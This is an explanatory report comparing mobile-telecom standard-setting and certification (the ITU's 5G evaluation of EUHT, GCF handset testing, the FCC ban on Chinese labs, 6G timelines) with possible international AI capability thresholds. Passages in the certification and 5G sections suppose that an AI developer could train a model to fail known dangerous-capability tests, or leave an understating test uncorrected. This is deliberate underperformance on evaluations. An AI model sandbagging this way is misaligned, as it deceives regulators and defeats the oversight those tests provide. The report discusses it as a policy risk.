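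The two main camps converged on one standard in the next generation without a treaty or an ITU ruling. 3GPP had designed Long Term Evolution (LTE), and Qualcomm was developing a competitor, Ultra Mobile Broadband, as the successor to cdma2000. Verizon Wireless, a large American cdmaOne and cdma2000 operator, chose LTE. 3GPP2 itself made the switch easier by adding a way for phones to move between cdma2000 and LTE networks, according to Fierce Network. Qualcomm stopped work on its own design in November 2008 and backed LTE. Engadget's *Qualcomm throws in the towel on UMB* (2008) noted that this left WiMAX, a wireless broadband system from outside both camps, as the only other contender.

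Marukawa argues that better chips had made the fight over standards less worthwhile. Once one cheap handset could use several kinds of network, customers lost little if their network used the losing standard, and companies had less to gain from getting their own standard adopted. Apple had taken no part in developing the standards, yet it outsold most of the firms that had. China continued to promote its own variant, TD-LTE, but handsets for China Mobile's network could also use ordinary LTE and three older systems, so its customers were not cut off as TD-SCDMA's had been.

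### What an umbrella would mean for a safety limit

The ITU kept the rival governments and companies within the organization by approving a design from each side under IMT-2000. This was tolerable for a compatibility standard. The main drawbacks were more complicated handsets and patchy roaming, and engineers and customers removed much of the problem over the next decade.

A safety limit would fare worse under the same arrangement. A phone that works on several networks protects its owner from other people's choice of standard, but a country's strict limit on AI models gives it little protection against a lax limit abroad. Suppose an agreement on AI recognised every government's own threshold for dangerous hacking ability. One government might restrict any model that can break into a small company's network unaided, while another restricts only models that can break into a bank. The second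 country could then comply fully with the agreement while one of its developers released a model that the first considers too dangerous, and criminals could use that model against targets in both countries.

Governments also could not count on the market to make the limits converge at a safe level. Operators moved to LTE because a bigger network was worth more to them. But AI developers choosing among approved limits would have a reason to prefer the one that was cheapest to meet, and governments that wanted to attract them would have a reason to offer it.

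A better version of the umbrella would let methods vary but hold them all to one minimum. The ITU did this to some extent by setting 3G targets that applied to any design, including 144 kilobits per second for users on the move and 2 megabits per second over limited areas. An AI agreement could likewise specify how hard it must be to misuse a model for a cyberattack, and let one country restrict access to the model while another requires the developer to train it to refuse. But the ITU's minimum was low enough to admit DECT, a standard for cordless home phones, and governments negotiating a minimum for AI would face the same temptation to lower it until everybody qualified. A country with a leading developer could also hold out for a weaker minimum, as Qualcomm held out with its patents, because a limit that left out some of the most capable models would be of little use to the other countries.

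## 5G: independent groups test whether a technology qualifies

For 5G, the ITU published performance thresholds in advance, explained how to test a design against them, and let outside groups do the testing. This is the closest parallel in telecom to testing an AI model against a published capability threshold. Most candidates passed easily. The difficult case was EUHT, a radio system from the Chinese company Nufront, which the ITU rejected in February 2025 after four rounds of evaluation.

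### What a 5G technology had to do

Manufacturers, operators, regulators, universities and governments contributed to the requirements. They agreed on a draft in Geneva in February 2017 (ITU, 2017). That November the ITU published the final text as Report M.2410, *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (2017). Its companion, Report M.2412, explains how to check each requirement.

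The ITU wanted 5G to serve three purposes: fast mobile internet, links dependable enough for uses such as controlling machinery, and connections for huge numbers of simple devices such as sensors. Evaluators checked these in five test environments, including an indoor hotspot, a dense city and open countryside. A design had to meet every requirement in all five, so a single failure was enough to keep it out. The ITU's *Summary of Step 4 of the IMT-2020 Process for Evaluation* (2020) lists the minimum values, among them these:

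| Requirement | Minimum | How evaluators checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak data rate | 20 gigabits per second to the phone, 10 from it | Calculation |
| Delay on dependable links | No more than 1 millisecond | Calculation |
| Reliability | 99.999 percent of short messages arrive within 1 millisecond at the edge of coverage | Simulation |
| Connection density | 1 million devices per square kilometre | Simulation |
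| Bandwidth | At least 100 megahertz | Inspection |

The 5G Infrastructure Association (2020), a European evaluation group, counts 16 characteristics, and evaluators can check all of them without a working radio. They inspect four by reading the design documents to see whether a feature is there. They calculate six, simulate five, and calculate or simulate the last depending on the design.

Evaluators test reliability with two simulations. In the first, they simulate a city of masts and phones and calculate the strength of each phone's signal relative to interference. They use the ratio that 95 percent of phones exceed to represent a user at the edge of coverage. In the second, they simulate sending short messages over a link of that quality and count how many arrive in time. They have to model the candidate's antennas, error correction and receiver themselves, which leaves plenty of room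 for disagreement.

### From invitation to approval

The process had eight steps, which the ITU's *Agreed ‘Way Forward’ Option 2* (2020) sets out with their dates:

1. In March 2016 the ITU invited proposals.
2. Companies and standards bodies developed their designs.
3. They submitted them by July 2019, each with a self-evaluation against the requirements.
4. Independent evaluation groups, which are outside bodies that register with the ITU, reported by February 2020.
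5. Meanwhile, the ITU coordinated the groups' work.
6. An ITU working party of governments and companies used the reports to judge whether each design met the minimum requirements.
7. The working party looked for consensus, for instance by grouping or modifying designs, and made its decision.
8. The ITU wrote the successful technologies into a recommendation, its name for a standard, with November 2020 as the target.

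Finished phones came later and went through separate tests at certification laboratories.

Much of the evaluation was public. In December 2019, about 100 people came to a two-day workshop in Geneva, where the applicants presented their designs and took questions, and ten evaluation groups explained their methods and interim results. The ITU also ran an online discussion area for the groups and applicants and published their objections and replies side by side.

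### Five approvals for nearly the same technology

The ITU received seven submissions and approved five of them in July 2020. Two came from 3GPP. One was its new radio design alone, which ten groups evaluated and passed, and the other combined that design with an upgraded version of LTE.

China and South Korea each made a submission under their own name, and the ITU describes both as "technically identical" to material 3GPP submitted. The fifth submission, 5Gi, came from the Indian standards body TSDSI, which had adapted 3GPP's design for large rural cells. Three groups confirmed that 5Gi met the requirements. TSDSI later agreed to merge it into 3GPP's specifications.

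In the 3G era, China spent heavily to build a network around its own TD-SCDMA. For 5G, it got a national entry on the ITU's list without having to support a separate technology. Governments negotiating AI thresholds might want something similar, and letting each of them publish the same thresholds as a national document would have little downside. But the five approvals are weak evidence that the ITU could settle a hard case, because they all came from one family of designs backed by most of the industry, while the other two applicants were outsiders.

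### Eight reports on EUHT

Eight groups reported on EUHT in 2020. Five found that it fell short on both fast mobile internet and dependable links, and a sixth on dependable links alone. The Canadian group could not reach a verdict, and a group from Beijing found that EUHT passed everything.

The Canadians gave up on evaluating EUHT for mostly practical reasons. Their simulator worked for the other candidates, but EUHT was so different that they would have had to write new parts for it. According to the ITU, they expected this to take at least as much effort as all their other evaluations combined. An unusual design was therefore at a disadvantage even if it was good, because the ITU needed positive evidence before it could approve anything.

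The groups that did finish reached very different results on reliability. The ITU allows one lost message in 100,000. The 5G Infrastructure Association calculated that EUHT would lose 460 in 100,000 on the way to the phone and 7,630 on the way back. The Beijing group reported losses of fewer than one in a million. Their results differed by a factor of several thousand, although both groups had confirmed that they followed M.2412.

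Nufront's explanation, after comparing the reports, was that the reliability figures from the 5G Infrastructure Association, the Japanese group 5GMF and the Chinese industry alliance CIRAT had all come from the same company, which it did not name. It argued that this company had misunderstood EUHT. In the company's simulation, EUHT was far less reliable than 3GPP's design, even though EUHT had eight antennas at the mast, compared with two for 3GPP's, and protected its messages about equally well.

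If Nufront was right about the shared source, three of the six failures rested on one reliability simulation. However, the Wireless World Research Forum (WWRF), an association that also evaluated EUHT, got 99.9942 percent, or about six lost messages in 100,000. This is much closer to the threshold than the other groups' results, but still fails.

### Who found that EUHT passed

The favourable evaluation came from the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology (BNRist). According to the ITU's *Summary Results of Evaluation by Beijing National Research Center for Information Science* (2020), the evaluators were from Tsinghua University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The latter is a state university that China's industry ministry helps to run.

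Nufront called the group "more neutral" than its critics, with some justification. Huawei, Nokia and ZTE, which sell equipment built to 3GPP's specifications, all supported the 5G Infrastructure Association's evaluation group, and a Nokia employee chaired it. The Japanese group belonged to 5GMF, a forum that describes promoting 5G as part of its work.

BNRist's work had the same weaknesses as Nufront's self-evaluation. EUHT sends a message several times to make it more robust. Critics read the specification as allowing at most four repetitions in the relevant mode, but Nufront and BNRist had both assumed 12 in one direction and eight in the other. Both had also tested performance at speed with one group of settings and spectrum efficiency with another, although M.2412 requires the same settings for both tests. Nufront replied that the critics had confused two modes, one of which allowed up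 to 32 repetitions, and that 3GPP had varied its settings too. The ITU recorded these replies without ruling on them. Because the two evaluations shared so many assumptions, BNRist's report does little to confirm Nufront's claims.

Commercial interest explains the split better than national loyalty does. CIRAT, a Chinese group, failed a Chinese technology, and two large Chinese manufacturers supported the European group that also failed it. Companies that had invested in 3GPP's design had little reason to welcome a competitor, though they could have had this motive and still been right about EUHT.

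Other groups were also only loosely independent. ATIS and TTA, the American and South Korean bodies that publish 3GPP's specifications, each had a group that evaluated 3GPP's design. In 2021 one ETSI committee evaluated a technology that another ETSI committee had submitted, according to the ITU's list of documents. The ITU guarded against bias mainly by having several groups with different interests evaluate the same design, which works better when the groups run their own simulations.

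### A second chance, and then two more

In July 2020 the working party had to decide how to handle the disagreement. A 2015 ITU resolution requires the organisation to "ensure" that approved technologies meet the requirements. The working party's chairman, who put a dictionary definition of "ensure" in his slides, took this to mean that the ITU must "have no doubt". On this reading, an unresolved dispute counted against the applicant, so EUHT could not go forward.

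Under the normal rules, Nufront would have had to restart the process and might have waited until 2023 or 2024 for an answer. Instead, the working party sent EUHT back to the evaluation groups, together with DECT-2020, the other doubtful candidate. Several participants insisted that this was a one-time exception. The working party had made another one-time exception in July 2019, when it gave three applicants until September to complete their self-evaluations. The ITU also froze both specifications in July 2020, so the applicants could supply more explanation but not redesign their systems.

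Seven groups reported on EUHT in this second round. In August 2021 the ITU held a five-day meeting solely to re-evaluate the two technologies, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The titles of papers on the ITU's website indicate that in September the Japanese and Indian groups were still questioning results that depended on combining several radio channels. EUHT had not qualified when the round ended in October.

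Nufront submitted a revised version of EUHT in early 2022. The ITU's *The Outcome for the “Nufront Proponent”* (2022) reports that six groups registered to evaluate it and four finished. BNRist again found that EUHT passed in all five environments, but the other three groups found failures in every environment they tested. The ITU concluded from the combined results that EUHT did not meet the requirements.

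The last attempt to qualify EUHT began in early 2024. To save work, the working party suggested that evaluators could focus on the requirements that some groups had found unmet in 2022. According to the ITU's *The Outcome for the “Nufront Proponent”* (2025), three groups reported: WWRF, the 5G India Forum and a group from the Japanese standards body ARIB. All three found that EUHT failed to meet requirements, and the ITU declined to qualify it in February 2025. The groups all agreed partly because BNRist had not taken part.

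The ITU gave EUHT plenty of time but held it to the same 2017 requirements throughout, although relaxing them would have ended the argument much sooner. The number of groups reporting on EUHT fell from eight in 2020 to three in 2025, and only the Indian group gave a verdict on all five environments in the final round. A system that relies on outside volunteer groups may struggle to keep them interested in retesting the same product.

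### How DECT-2020 got through

DECT-2020 is a successor to the cordless-phone standard that the ITU had admitted to the 3G family. Its backers, ETSI and an industry association, the DECT Forum, submitted it as a package with 3GPP's new radio design. The package had to pass in all five environments, but each part needed to pass in only two. DECT-2020 could therefore focus on dependable links and large numbers of devices, while 3GPP's design covered fast mobile internet.

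In 2020 it still looked doubtful that DECT-2020 would qualify. Three of the four groups that evaluated it found that its links weren't dependable enough. The fourth, from Canada, found that they were, but couldn't judge whether the technology could connect enough devices. DECT-2020 uses a mesh, in which devices relay messages for one another, and the Canadians complained that M.2412 had no procedure for simulating a mesh alongside a conventional network. The applicants answered that their mesh didn't need a conventional network. They also objected that two groups had submitted identical simulation results, which showed surprisingly large gains for users who already had a good signal.

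Six groups reported on DECT-2020 in the second round, and this time it succeeded. WWRF, one of the evaluators, describes it as the first non-cellular 5G technology. The applicants could not change the frozen specification between rounds, so better documents and further discussion probably explain much of the different result. At least some of the doubts in 2020 were therefore about the evaluation rather than the radio.

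The best argument for the extension is that keeping strictly to the ITU's timetable would have shut out a technology that turned out to meet the requirements. The episode also suggests that the first result for an unfamiliar design deserves less confidence than its numerical precision would normally justify. Evaluators had years of experience with 3GPP's approach, and some had calibrated their simulators against 3GPP's results, but the Chinese evaluation group noted that DECT-2020's self-evaluation contained no calibration results.

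### What rejection meant

The ITU's refusal denied Nufront the IMT-2020 label and the access to spectrum that can come with it, but anyone with permission to transmit could still buy and use EUHT. Nufront told the evaluators that the system was already running on the high-speed railway between Beijing and Tianjin, and that a subway used it to carry train-control signals.

Nufront also cited the railway as evidence that the critics had misread its specification. They seemed to think that EUHT sent the signals it uses to track a changing radio channel only at the start of each transmission frame. Nufront replied that such a system could not have worked on a fast train. This was a reasonable answer to that criticism, but a railway link does not show that a system could serve a million devices per square kilometre. For most of the requirements, nobody could have built a realistic test in time.

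Testing on paper made sense for 5G because it let the ITU judge designs before operators had spent money on them, but the results depended heavily on the evaluators' assumptions. AI testers have an advantage because they can run the finished model, although their results depend on how they elicit its capabilities, much as EUHT's results depended on the assumed repetitions and antennas.

The process also relied on every applicant wanting to meet the standard. Nufront submitted three versions of its specification, answered the evaluators' questions and sent a long set of slides correcting what it saw as their mistakes. The evaluators could therefore concentrate on catching exaggeration, such as an overly generous number of repetitions. An AI developer near a capability threshold would have much less reason to correct a test that understated its model's capabilities.

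## Handset certification and the dispute over Chinese laboratories

The groups that evaluated EUHT built their own simulations and reached very different results. Phone testers largely avoid this problem by using the same written tests, test software and procedure for checking the equipment. A manufacturer can have a phone tested once and offer it to operators around the world. But governments can agree on how to test a phone and still distrust the laboratory that tests it. In October 2026 the American telecom regulator voted to stop accepting tests from laboratories in China, which had tested more than four-fifths of the new devices approved for the American market in 2025. Its main worries were who might control those laboratories and what they might learn from the products.

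### From a "shall" to a verdict

A 3GPP specification uses "shall" for anything that a phone must do. For example, TS 38.331 specifies the messages that control the 5G radio link. Under this specification, if the network orders a connected phone to change its radio settings, the phone shall make the change and send a message to confirm it. Without that message, the network can't tell whether the phone has followed the order.

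*Testing the conformance of mobile devices implemented based on the 3GPP standards* (Genoud, 2026) explains how such a requirement becomes a test. Fifteen of 3GPP's 16 working groups design the system, and the remaining one, RAN5, writes tests for phones. RAN5 starts on a feature once the designers have finished it, if enough companies are interested. Its engineers pick out the requirements and turn each one into a test purpose, a short statement of what the phone must do and when. Here, the purpose is to check that a connected phone confirms an order to change its settings. The engineers then group related purposes into a test case and describe it in detail in ordinary prose.

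Two programmers could still interpret the written tests differently, so a team called Task Force 160 translates the signalling tests into TTCN-3, a programming language for testing. Engineers using TTCN-3 have to define exactly what type of data each message contains. The language also has built-in tools for setting timers, comparing a phone's answer with the expected one and assigning a verdict. In the example, the program sends the order and waits. The phone passes if the right confirmation arrives in time, and fails if it sends something else or nothing.

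The program runs on a system simulator, a machine that imitates a mobile network. The phone connects to it by cable or, for the highest 5G frequencies, over the air in a test chamber. Before RAN5 accepts the code, engineers have to run it successfully against a real device of the kind customers will use. They submit a log of the run along with any corrections to the code or the prose.

When one of the first GSM phones and a simulator gave different results, testers could not be sure which of them had implemented the specification correctly. Colin Hamling, who helped the British operator Cellnet develop an early simulator, recalls this problem in *A Foundation for the Future*, an in-house history of the Global Certification Forum (GCF), the industry's main certification body. The situation had improved little by the start of 3G, when each testing company used its own programming languages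 and protocols.

Hill explains in *How GCF supports the 5G device ecosystem* that test equipment makers must also show that their platforms run each test properly, accurately and repeatably. A laboratory can then run the tests on a validated platform and report a verdict for each.

Manufacturers can use the same platforms in-house, so they can usually predict the result before applying for a certificate. This is mostly harmless, because a phone adjusted to pass the tests is also more likely to work on a real network. But an AI developer that had the test tasks in advance could train its model to fail them, and the test would then be a poor measure of what the model can do.

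Task Force 160 maintains about 7,000 test cases in more than 30 suites, covering 3G, 4G and 5G. Genoud counts 22 experts on the 2026 team, based in China, France, Germany, India, Spain and the United Kingdom. 3GPP's member companies lend the staff, and the team publishes its code every two or three months. The team is small for the size of the industry, but it can rely on thousands of other engineers to specify what a phone must do.

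Tests still arrive later than the technology. In 2019, as the first 5G phones were appearing, GCF's general manager told Hill that 5G had about 6,000 test cases. He called the number GCF had validated "a drop in the ocean".

### Why the industry built its own scheme

Mobile companies founded GCF because European law was about to drop a requirement of the old type-approval system, proof that phones worked with networks. A new directive on radio and telecom equipment kept only the requirements that lawmakers considered essential, which did not include working properly with a network.

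Operators were alarmed, because GSM's appeal depended on phones that worked abroad as well as at home. They first tried to create a replacement through their trade association, the GSMA, but this proved complicated and expensive. Manufacturers were at first glad to be free of the regulation and resisted a new scheme. According to GCF, they dropped their opposition when they realised that their sales also depended on phones and networks working together.

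On 24 August 1999, eight manufacturers, ten operators and two trade associations met in London and agreed on a voluntary scheme for certifying handsets. Decisions would need a majority of the operators and a majority of the manufacturers, so operators could not impose expensive tests on manufacturers, nor could manufacturers weaken the scheme by themselves. No single company had a veto, whereas France and Germany had vetoes in the GSM committee.

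Operators and manufacturers soon disagreed about how much to test. Operators wanted more tests, while manufacturers wanted to test only features that the specifications explicitly defined. GCF adopted a rule that every test must correspond to a written requirement in a core specification. An operator that wanted phones to do something more had to persuade 3GPP to require it first. The rule also gave both sides a text to consult when they disagreed about a result. Testers of an AI model's dangerous abilities have no such text. GCF later added checks on things such as battery life and antenna performance, but certification did not require them.

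Manufacturers and operators also disagreed about how quickly new tests should take effect. Manufacturers wanted six months to prepare, while operators wanted two weeks. They settled on 110 days at a meeting hosted by Nokia in Helsinki.

GCF certified its first phone, the Nokia 6210, on 17 May 2000, less than nine months after the London meeting. Only Nokia and Motorola obtained certificates that year, for 12 devices between them. In 2025 GCF certified 674 devices from 106 manufacturers, including phones, tablets, wearables and cars' communication units.

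No law required any of these certificates. The scheme was effective because operators, the manufacturers' largest customers, sold many of the phones themselves and could refuse to stock uncertified ones. Operators had good reason to be strict, since subscribers were likely to blame the network for dropped calls.

Operators also saved money by relying on a common certificate. They often retested phones in their own laboratories, regardless of others' results. In 2011 Verizon became the first American operator to join GCF, and one of its former managers told GCF that adopting the scheme had cut Verizon's certification costs significantly.

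Operators are less demanding about simple products. Many of the earliest 4G devices, which handled only data and had few features, went on sale without certificates. More customers now buy phones from ordinary shops and websites, which also gives operators less control over what connects to their networks. Even so, GCF's membership has continued to grow.

Laboratories varied in quality even though they used the same tests. GCF also requires field trials on live networks, where conditions are messier than in a simulator. Networks often lacked the newest features, so engineers had to travel to one that had them or ask for an exemption. Kevin Spalding, who founded a company to run these trials, found that some laboratories followed different methods. GCF hired an independent consultant to measure the variation and appointed a full-time quality manager in 2019, 20 years after the London agreement.

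### Certificates and government approval

A phone may need several approvals, which don't all cover the same things. North American operators originally set up GCF's American counterpart, PTCRB, for their own market. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, runs PTCRB's certification programme. Most operators in PTCRB also belong to GCF, and both organisations use validated platforms to run 3GPP's tests.

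| Approval | Who requires it | What it mainly covers | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCF or PTCRB certificate | Operators | Whether the device follows 3GPP's specifications and works with networks | Operators may refuse to sell it |
| An operator's own acceptance test | One operator | Whether the device suits that network's settings | That operator may refuse to sell it |
| State approval | A government | Interference, radio exposure and electrical safety | Selling it is illegal |

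GCF and PTCRB check that phones meet a compatibility standard, while government approval mostly covers safety and the use of the airwaves. A phone could pass every GCF test and still be illegal to sell in the United States. The dispute over Chinese laboratories concerns government approval, and the American rules do not stop GCF from accepting those laboratories' results.

### How one government accepts another's tests

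The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is responsible for approving radio devices but delegates much of the work. A laboratory measures a device's emissions and writes a report. A certification body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the device.

Mutual recognition agreements allow some testing and certification to happen abroad. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), an order adopted on 30 April 2026, lists eight such agreements, including those with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. Limited agreements cover only test data, while fuller ones also cover approvals, so a certification body in Germany can approve a device for sale in the United States. Partner governments nominate laboratories they have found competent. The United States can still challenge the competence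 of a partner's certification body and stop recognising it.

Until 2015, testing and certification had to take place in the United States or a partner country, according to the FCC (2026). The FCC then began to accept laboratories from elsewhere, but all 39 certification bodies it recognises are still in the United States or seven partner countries. China has no mutual recognition agreement with the United States, so its laboratories qualified through American accreditation bodies that the FCC had authorised to assess them.

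Chinese laboratories came to dominate device testing for FCC approval. In 2024 American laboratories tested only 3.6 percent of the devices that received FCC identification numbers, and laboratories in partner countries tested another 12.5 percent. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, reports that Chinese laboratories tested more than 82 percent of new devices approved in 2025. The United States had therefore come to depend on Chinese laboratories without any promise that China would accept American tests in return.

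The accreditation bodies checked whether a laboratory was competent, consistent and impartial. They did not consider national security, which became the FCC's main concern.

### The laboratories the FCC removed

On 22 May 2025 the FCC (2025) adopted rules barring laboratories and certification bodies that foreign adversaries own, control or direct. The ban also covers bodies tied to companies on several American lists of security threats. Ownership of 10 percent or more counts as control, and laboratories must report any stake of 5 percent or more.

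The FCC began enforcing the rules that September. By April 2026 it had refused, withdrawn or declined to renew recognition for 23 laboratories by its own count, although its list includes one laboratory twice and another passage in the same order mentions 21. They included laboratories belonging to CAICT, a Chinese government research academy, and others whose names suggested Western partners, such as UL-CCIC and TUV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo). The removals affected only a small part of the system, since 603 laboratories worldwide were still recognised, according to the order.

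The FCC removed the laboratories for their ties to the Chinese state, without having to show that they had falsified results. It was partly concerned that secrets could leak, because laboratories often receive products months before they go on sale. The Justice Department warned that a foreign adversary could use this access to steal designs and business information. The FCC also relied on an argument from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, that some countries' security laws can force companies to help their intelligence services.

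These risks are plausible, but some of the evidence is indirect. The FCC illustrates how quickly competitors can copy a new technology by citing a book's account of Apple executives stunned that Huawei, Oppo and Vivo had imitated features of the iPhone X within months. The cited passage does not link the imitation to a test laboratory. Rivals could have copied much of what it describes, including the wallpaper and the marketing videos, from the finished phone and Apple's advertising.

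The FCC has also acted against a laboratory for its conduct. Telecompaper's *FCC bars Chinese test lab from delivering US certification testing* reports that the agency began proceedings against SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, after investigators obtained an admission about material the laboratory had submitted. Unreliable test reports are a good reason to reject a laboratory, whoever owns it.

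The FCC also continued to pursue ownership cases. In November 2026, four months after opening proceedings, it removed SGS-CSTC Shenzhen from its device testing program over a state-owned stake, according to *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026).

Several companies and trade groups had urged the FCC to target bad laboratories through closer oversight instead of banning whole countries. Certification bodies already have to retest samples of the products they approve, and the FCC could audit more of them. Retesting works well against false measurements because another laboratory can measure the same phone model's emissions again. But it can't show whether the first laboratory passed the design to a competitor, so a government worried about theft has to decide in advance which laboratories to trust.

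### A proposal in April and a ban in October

On 30 April 2026 the FCC adopted a fast track for devices tested in what it calls trusted laboratories. These are in the United States, or in places with a mutual recognition agreement or a trade agreement that promises similar treatment. The fast track applies to new kinds of technology that FCC staff must review before a certification body can approve them. The review typically takes two to six weeks. Devices tested in trusted laboratories get a shorter queue, and fewer categories of them need the review.

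The FCC estimated that applicants would save about $770,000 a year, a small amount for the electronics industry. But it deliberately left out the benefit of getting products to market sooner, which is probably worth much more to a phone manufacturer than the engineers' time.

At the same meeting, the FCC proposed to stop recognising any laboratory in a country without a reciprocal agreement, with a two-year phase-out. *FCC Adopts Rules Prohibiting the Use of Testing Labs in Non-MRA Countries*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, reported the ban as already approved, but the FCC had only asked for comments on it. Chinese laboratories that met the ownership rules could still test devices for the American market.

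The FCC unanimously adopted the ban six months later, on 29 October. It takes effect on 1 December 2028 and covers laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies in China and other "non-reciprocal economies", as Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) reports. A laboratory in China will then lose its recognition even if it has no connection to the state and has never reported a false result.

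China's commerce ministry objected the next day. It argued that moving the testing would raise costs and delay products, and threatened further measures if the United States went ahead. It had already taken countermeasures against earlier restrictions, according to Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026).

The ministry has a point about the cost. Manufacturers have about two years to find other laboratories for most of the devices they sell in the United States, and American laboratories tested only about 4 percent in 2025. Laboratories in partner countries can take some of the work, but they also started with a small share.

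China's market regulator had also challenged an April rule that makes laboratories disclose how many employees work on FCC testing and where. It cited the non-discrimination provisions of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The FCC replied that those provisions do not apply to the requirements for laboratory accreditation. China therefore had no quick way to restore recognition through international trade rules.

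The FCC has two reasons for the ban, and they call for different remedies. The two governments could address its complaint that China does not give American laboratories equal treatment by negotiating a mutual recognition agreement, under which each would accept the other's test reports. China says it repeatedly proposed talks and that the United States responded negatively. But an agreement would do little about the FCC's security concerns, which include spying. FCC chairman Brendan Carr warned that Chinese laboratories could admit insecure equipment, disrupt networks or steal intellectual property, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

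Engineers in China and Europe still write phone tests together in Task Force 160. They don't need to trust one another much, because anyone can read the published code and try it on a phone. Running a test requires more trust, because the laboratory handles the product in private and others may see only its report.

Governments could try the same division of labour for AI, writing the tests together and running them at home. This would keep each country's models out of foreign laboratories, but each government would have to trust the other's results. A regulator that doubts a report on a phone's emissions can obtain the phone and measure it again. It usually could not retest an unreleased foreign AI model, and the developer's government might be as reluctant to hand the model over as the FCC is to let Chinese laboratories see new phones.

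## 6G: writing a generation in stages under export controls

In June 2026, less than two months after the FCC proposed to ban test laboratories in China, engineers from American and Chinese companies met in Singapore and agreed on deadlines for 3GPP's first 6G specifications. One of those companies, Huawei, had been under US export controls for seven years. The controls at first drove some American engineers out of discussions with Huawei, but the US government later decided it preferred that they take part.

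### What 6G has to do

The ITU began by describing what 6G would be for. Its *Framework and overall objectives of the future development of IMT for 2030* (2023), known as Recommendation M.2160, covers six uses. Three extend the three purposes of 5G. The others are coverage for poorly served places, support for AI, and sensing, in which the network uses radio waves to locate objects even if they carry no phone.

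The working party took until February 2026 to turn these uses into 20 performance requirements. Lee, in *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization*, counts 14 that carry over from 5G, many with higher values, and six new ones on matters such as positioning, sensing and resilience. The ITU counts seven new ones, and adds that meeting the requirements does not guarantee performance in a real network. In June the working party finished the guidelines for evaluating candidates. Evaluators will inspect, calculate and simulate, as they did for 5G, but in seven test environments instead of five.

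The entry rules have become harder for specialised designs. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Oct 2026* (2026), the October draft requires a single radio design to pass in at least six environments and to meet the requirements for either wide coverage or AI. The designs in a package must together pass in all seven environments, and each must pass in at least four, including two for fast mobile internet. DECT-2020 got into the 5G family as part of a package, but such a specialised design could not get into 6G under these rules, which suit large general-purpose systems such as 3GPP's.

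The working party's parent, Study Group 5, met on 30 November and 1 December 2026 and was due to approve the requirements and guidelines on the second day. The ITU's list of meeting papers is from the first day, so it does not show whether the study group approved them. Companies can submit candidates from February 2027 until February 2029, and the working party plans to complete the 6G standard in June 2030. IEEE ComSoc guesses that final approval will come in November or December of that year.

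### How 3GPP makes a decision

IEEE ComSoc expects most of the proposals to come from 3GPP, probably through its American partner, ATIS. 3GPP is not a legal entity, so another organization has to submit its work. Companies take part in 3GPP by joining one of its seven partner organizations.

Under 3GPP's working rules (3GPP, 2026), a company writes up its idea as a contribution and takes it to the working group for the relevant part of the system. A new task, called a work item, needs the support of at least four members, and 3GPP expects them to help with the work. The working groups report to three larger groups, which meet every three months and cover radio, the overall system, and the core network and phones.

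All these groups try to decide by consensus, which the rules define as "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, so one company that keeps objecting cannot necessarily stop a decision. At a face-to-face meeting, only delegates attending in person may object.

When a large majority favours one approach and a small minority keeps opposing it, the chair can declare a "working agreement". The engineers then continue working as if they had agreed, much as the GSM committee did after Madeira. Opponents have until a week before the next suitable meeting to challenge the agreement and force a vote. If they win, the group has to reverse every change it made because of the agreement.

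A proposal passes with 71 percent of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If 100 members vote, 30 can block a proposal, but they would need 41 allies to pass one of their own. The committee that oversees 3GPP uses the same threshold and gives each of the seven standards bodies one vote. If all seven vote, five votes are just over 71 percent and enough to pass a decision, so neither the American body nor the Chinese one can block it alone.

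Some political disputes never reach a vote because 3GPP has to include any option that a country's regulations require. Under its rules, the technical groups may not debate whether such an option belongs in the specification. Governments can therefore get their requirements included without persuading foreign engineers that those requirements are sensible. This works because an option for one country need not affect phones elsewhere.

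Once a specification is reasonably stable, nobody can alter it without a change request, which sets out the exact change. A working group can agree to a request, but its parent group normally makes the final decision. *How a 3GPP document is made* counts 516,786 change requests on record. Rival companies cooperate mostly through this sort of work, on questions too minor to need a minister's attention.

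### Three stages, each frozen in turn

3GPP writes a release in three stages. 3GPP's *Releases* traces this approach to a method the ITU devised for telephone services. Suppose an airport wants its mobile network to spot drones. At stage 1, engineers describe the service as the airport would see it, with the network reporting a drone's position and speed. At stage 2, they work out the architecture, including which parts of the network collect the radio reflections, which calculate the position, and what information passes between them. At stage 3, they define the protocols, meaning the messages and the rules for exchanging them.

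Each stage ends in a freeze. After that, companies can no longer add or change functions, except to align an earlier stage with a later one. They can still correct mistakes, and 3GPP expects many corrections for at least two years after a release ends.

The first 6G specifications will be part of Release 21. *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety* (Lipford, 2026) gives most of the dates agreed in Singapore, and *Building the 6G standard* (Montojo, 2026) adds the one for the physical layer, which turns data into radio signals.

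| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Stage 1 freeze, and approval of the package of work for the release |
| March 2028 | Architecture due to be 80 percent complete |
| June 2028 | Stage 2 freeze |
| September 2028 | Physical layer freeze |
| December 2028 | Stage 3 freeze |
| March 2029 | Final code freeze |

The code in the last row is a machine-readable description of the messages, written in a notation called ASN.1 that specifies each field exactly enough for a computer to check. 3GPP leaves three months between the protocol freeze and the code freeze to review and correct these descriptions, because if two phones use different lengths for one field, they may misread everything after it.

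In practice the stages overlap. In June 2026, according to Lipford, the working group for services had written only about 20 percent of the 6G requirements, after a study of more than 200 possible uses. Another group was already about halfway through its study of the architecture, and the main radio study was 39 percent complete. Waiting for each stage to finish would take longer, but some of the early work may have to change when the requirements do.

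3GPP's timetable also leaves little time before the ITU's deadline. The ITU will stop taking candidates 12 days before a meeting in February 2029, about two months after the protocol freeze and before the code freeze. Its evaluators will therefore start with a design whose code 3GPP may still be correcting. This should matter less to them than to a phone manufacturer, because they mostly work from calculations and simulations.

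### What a freeze gives a chip designer

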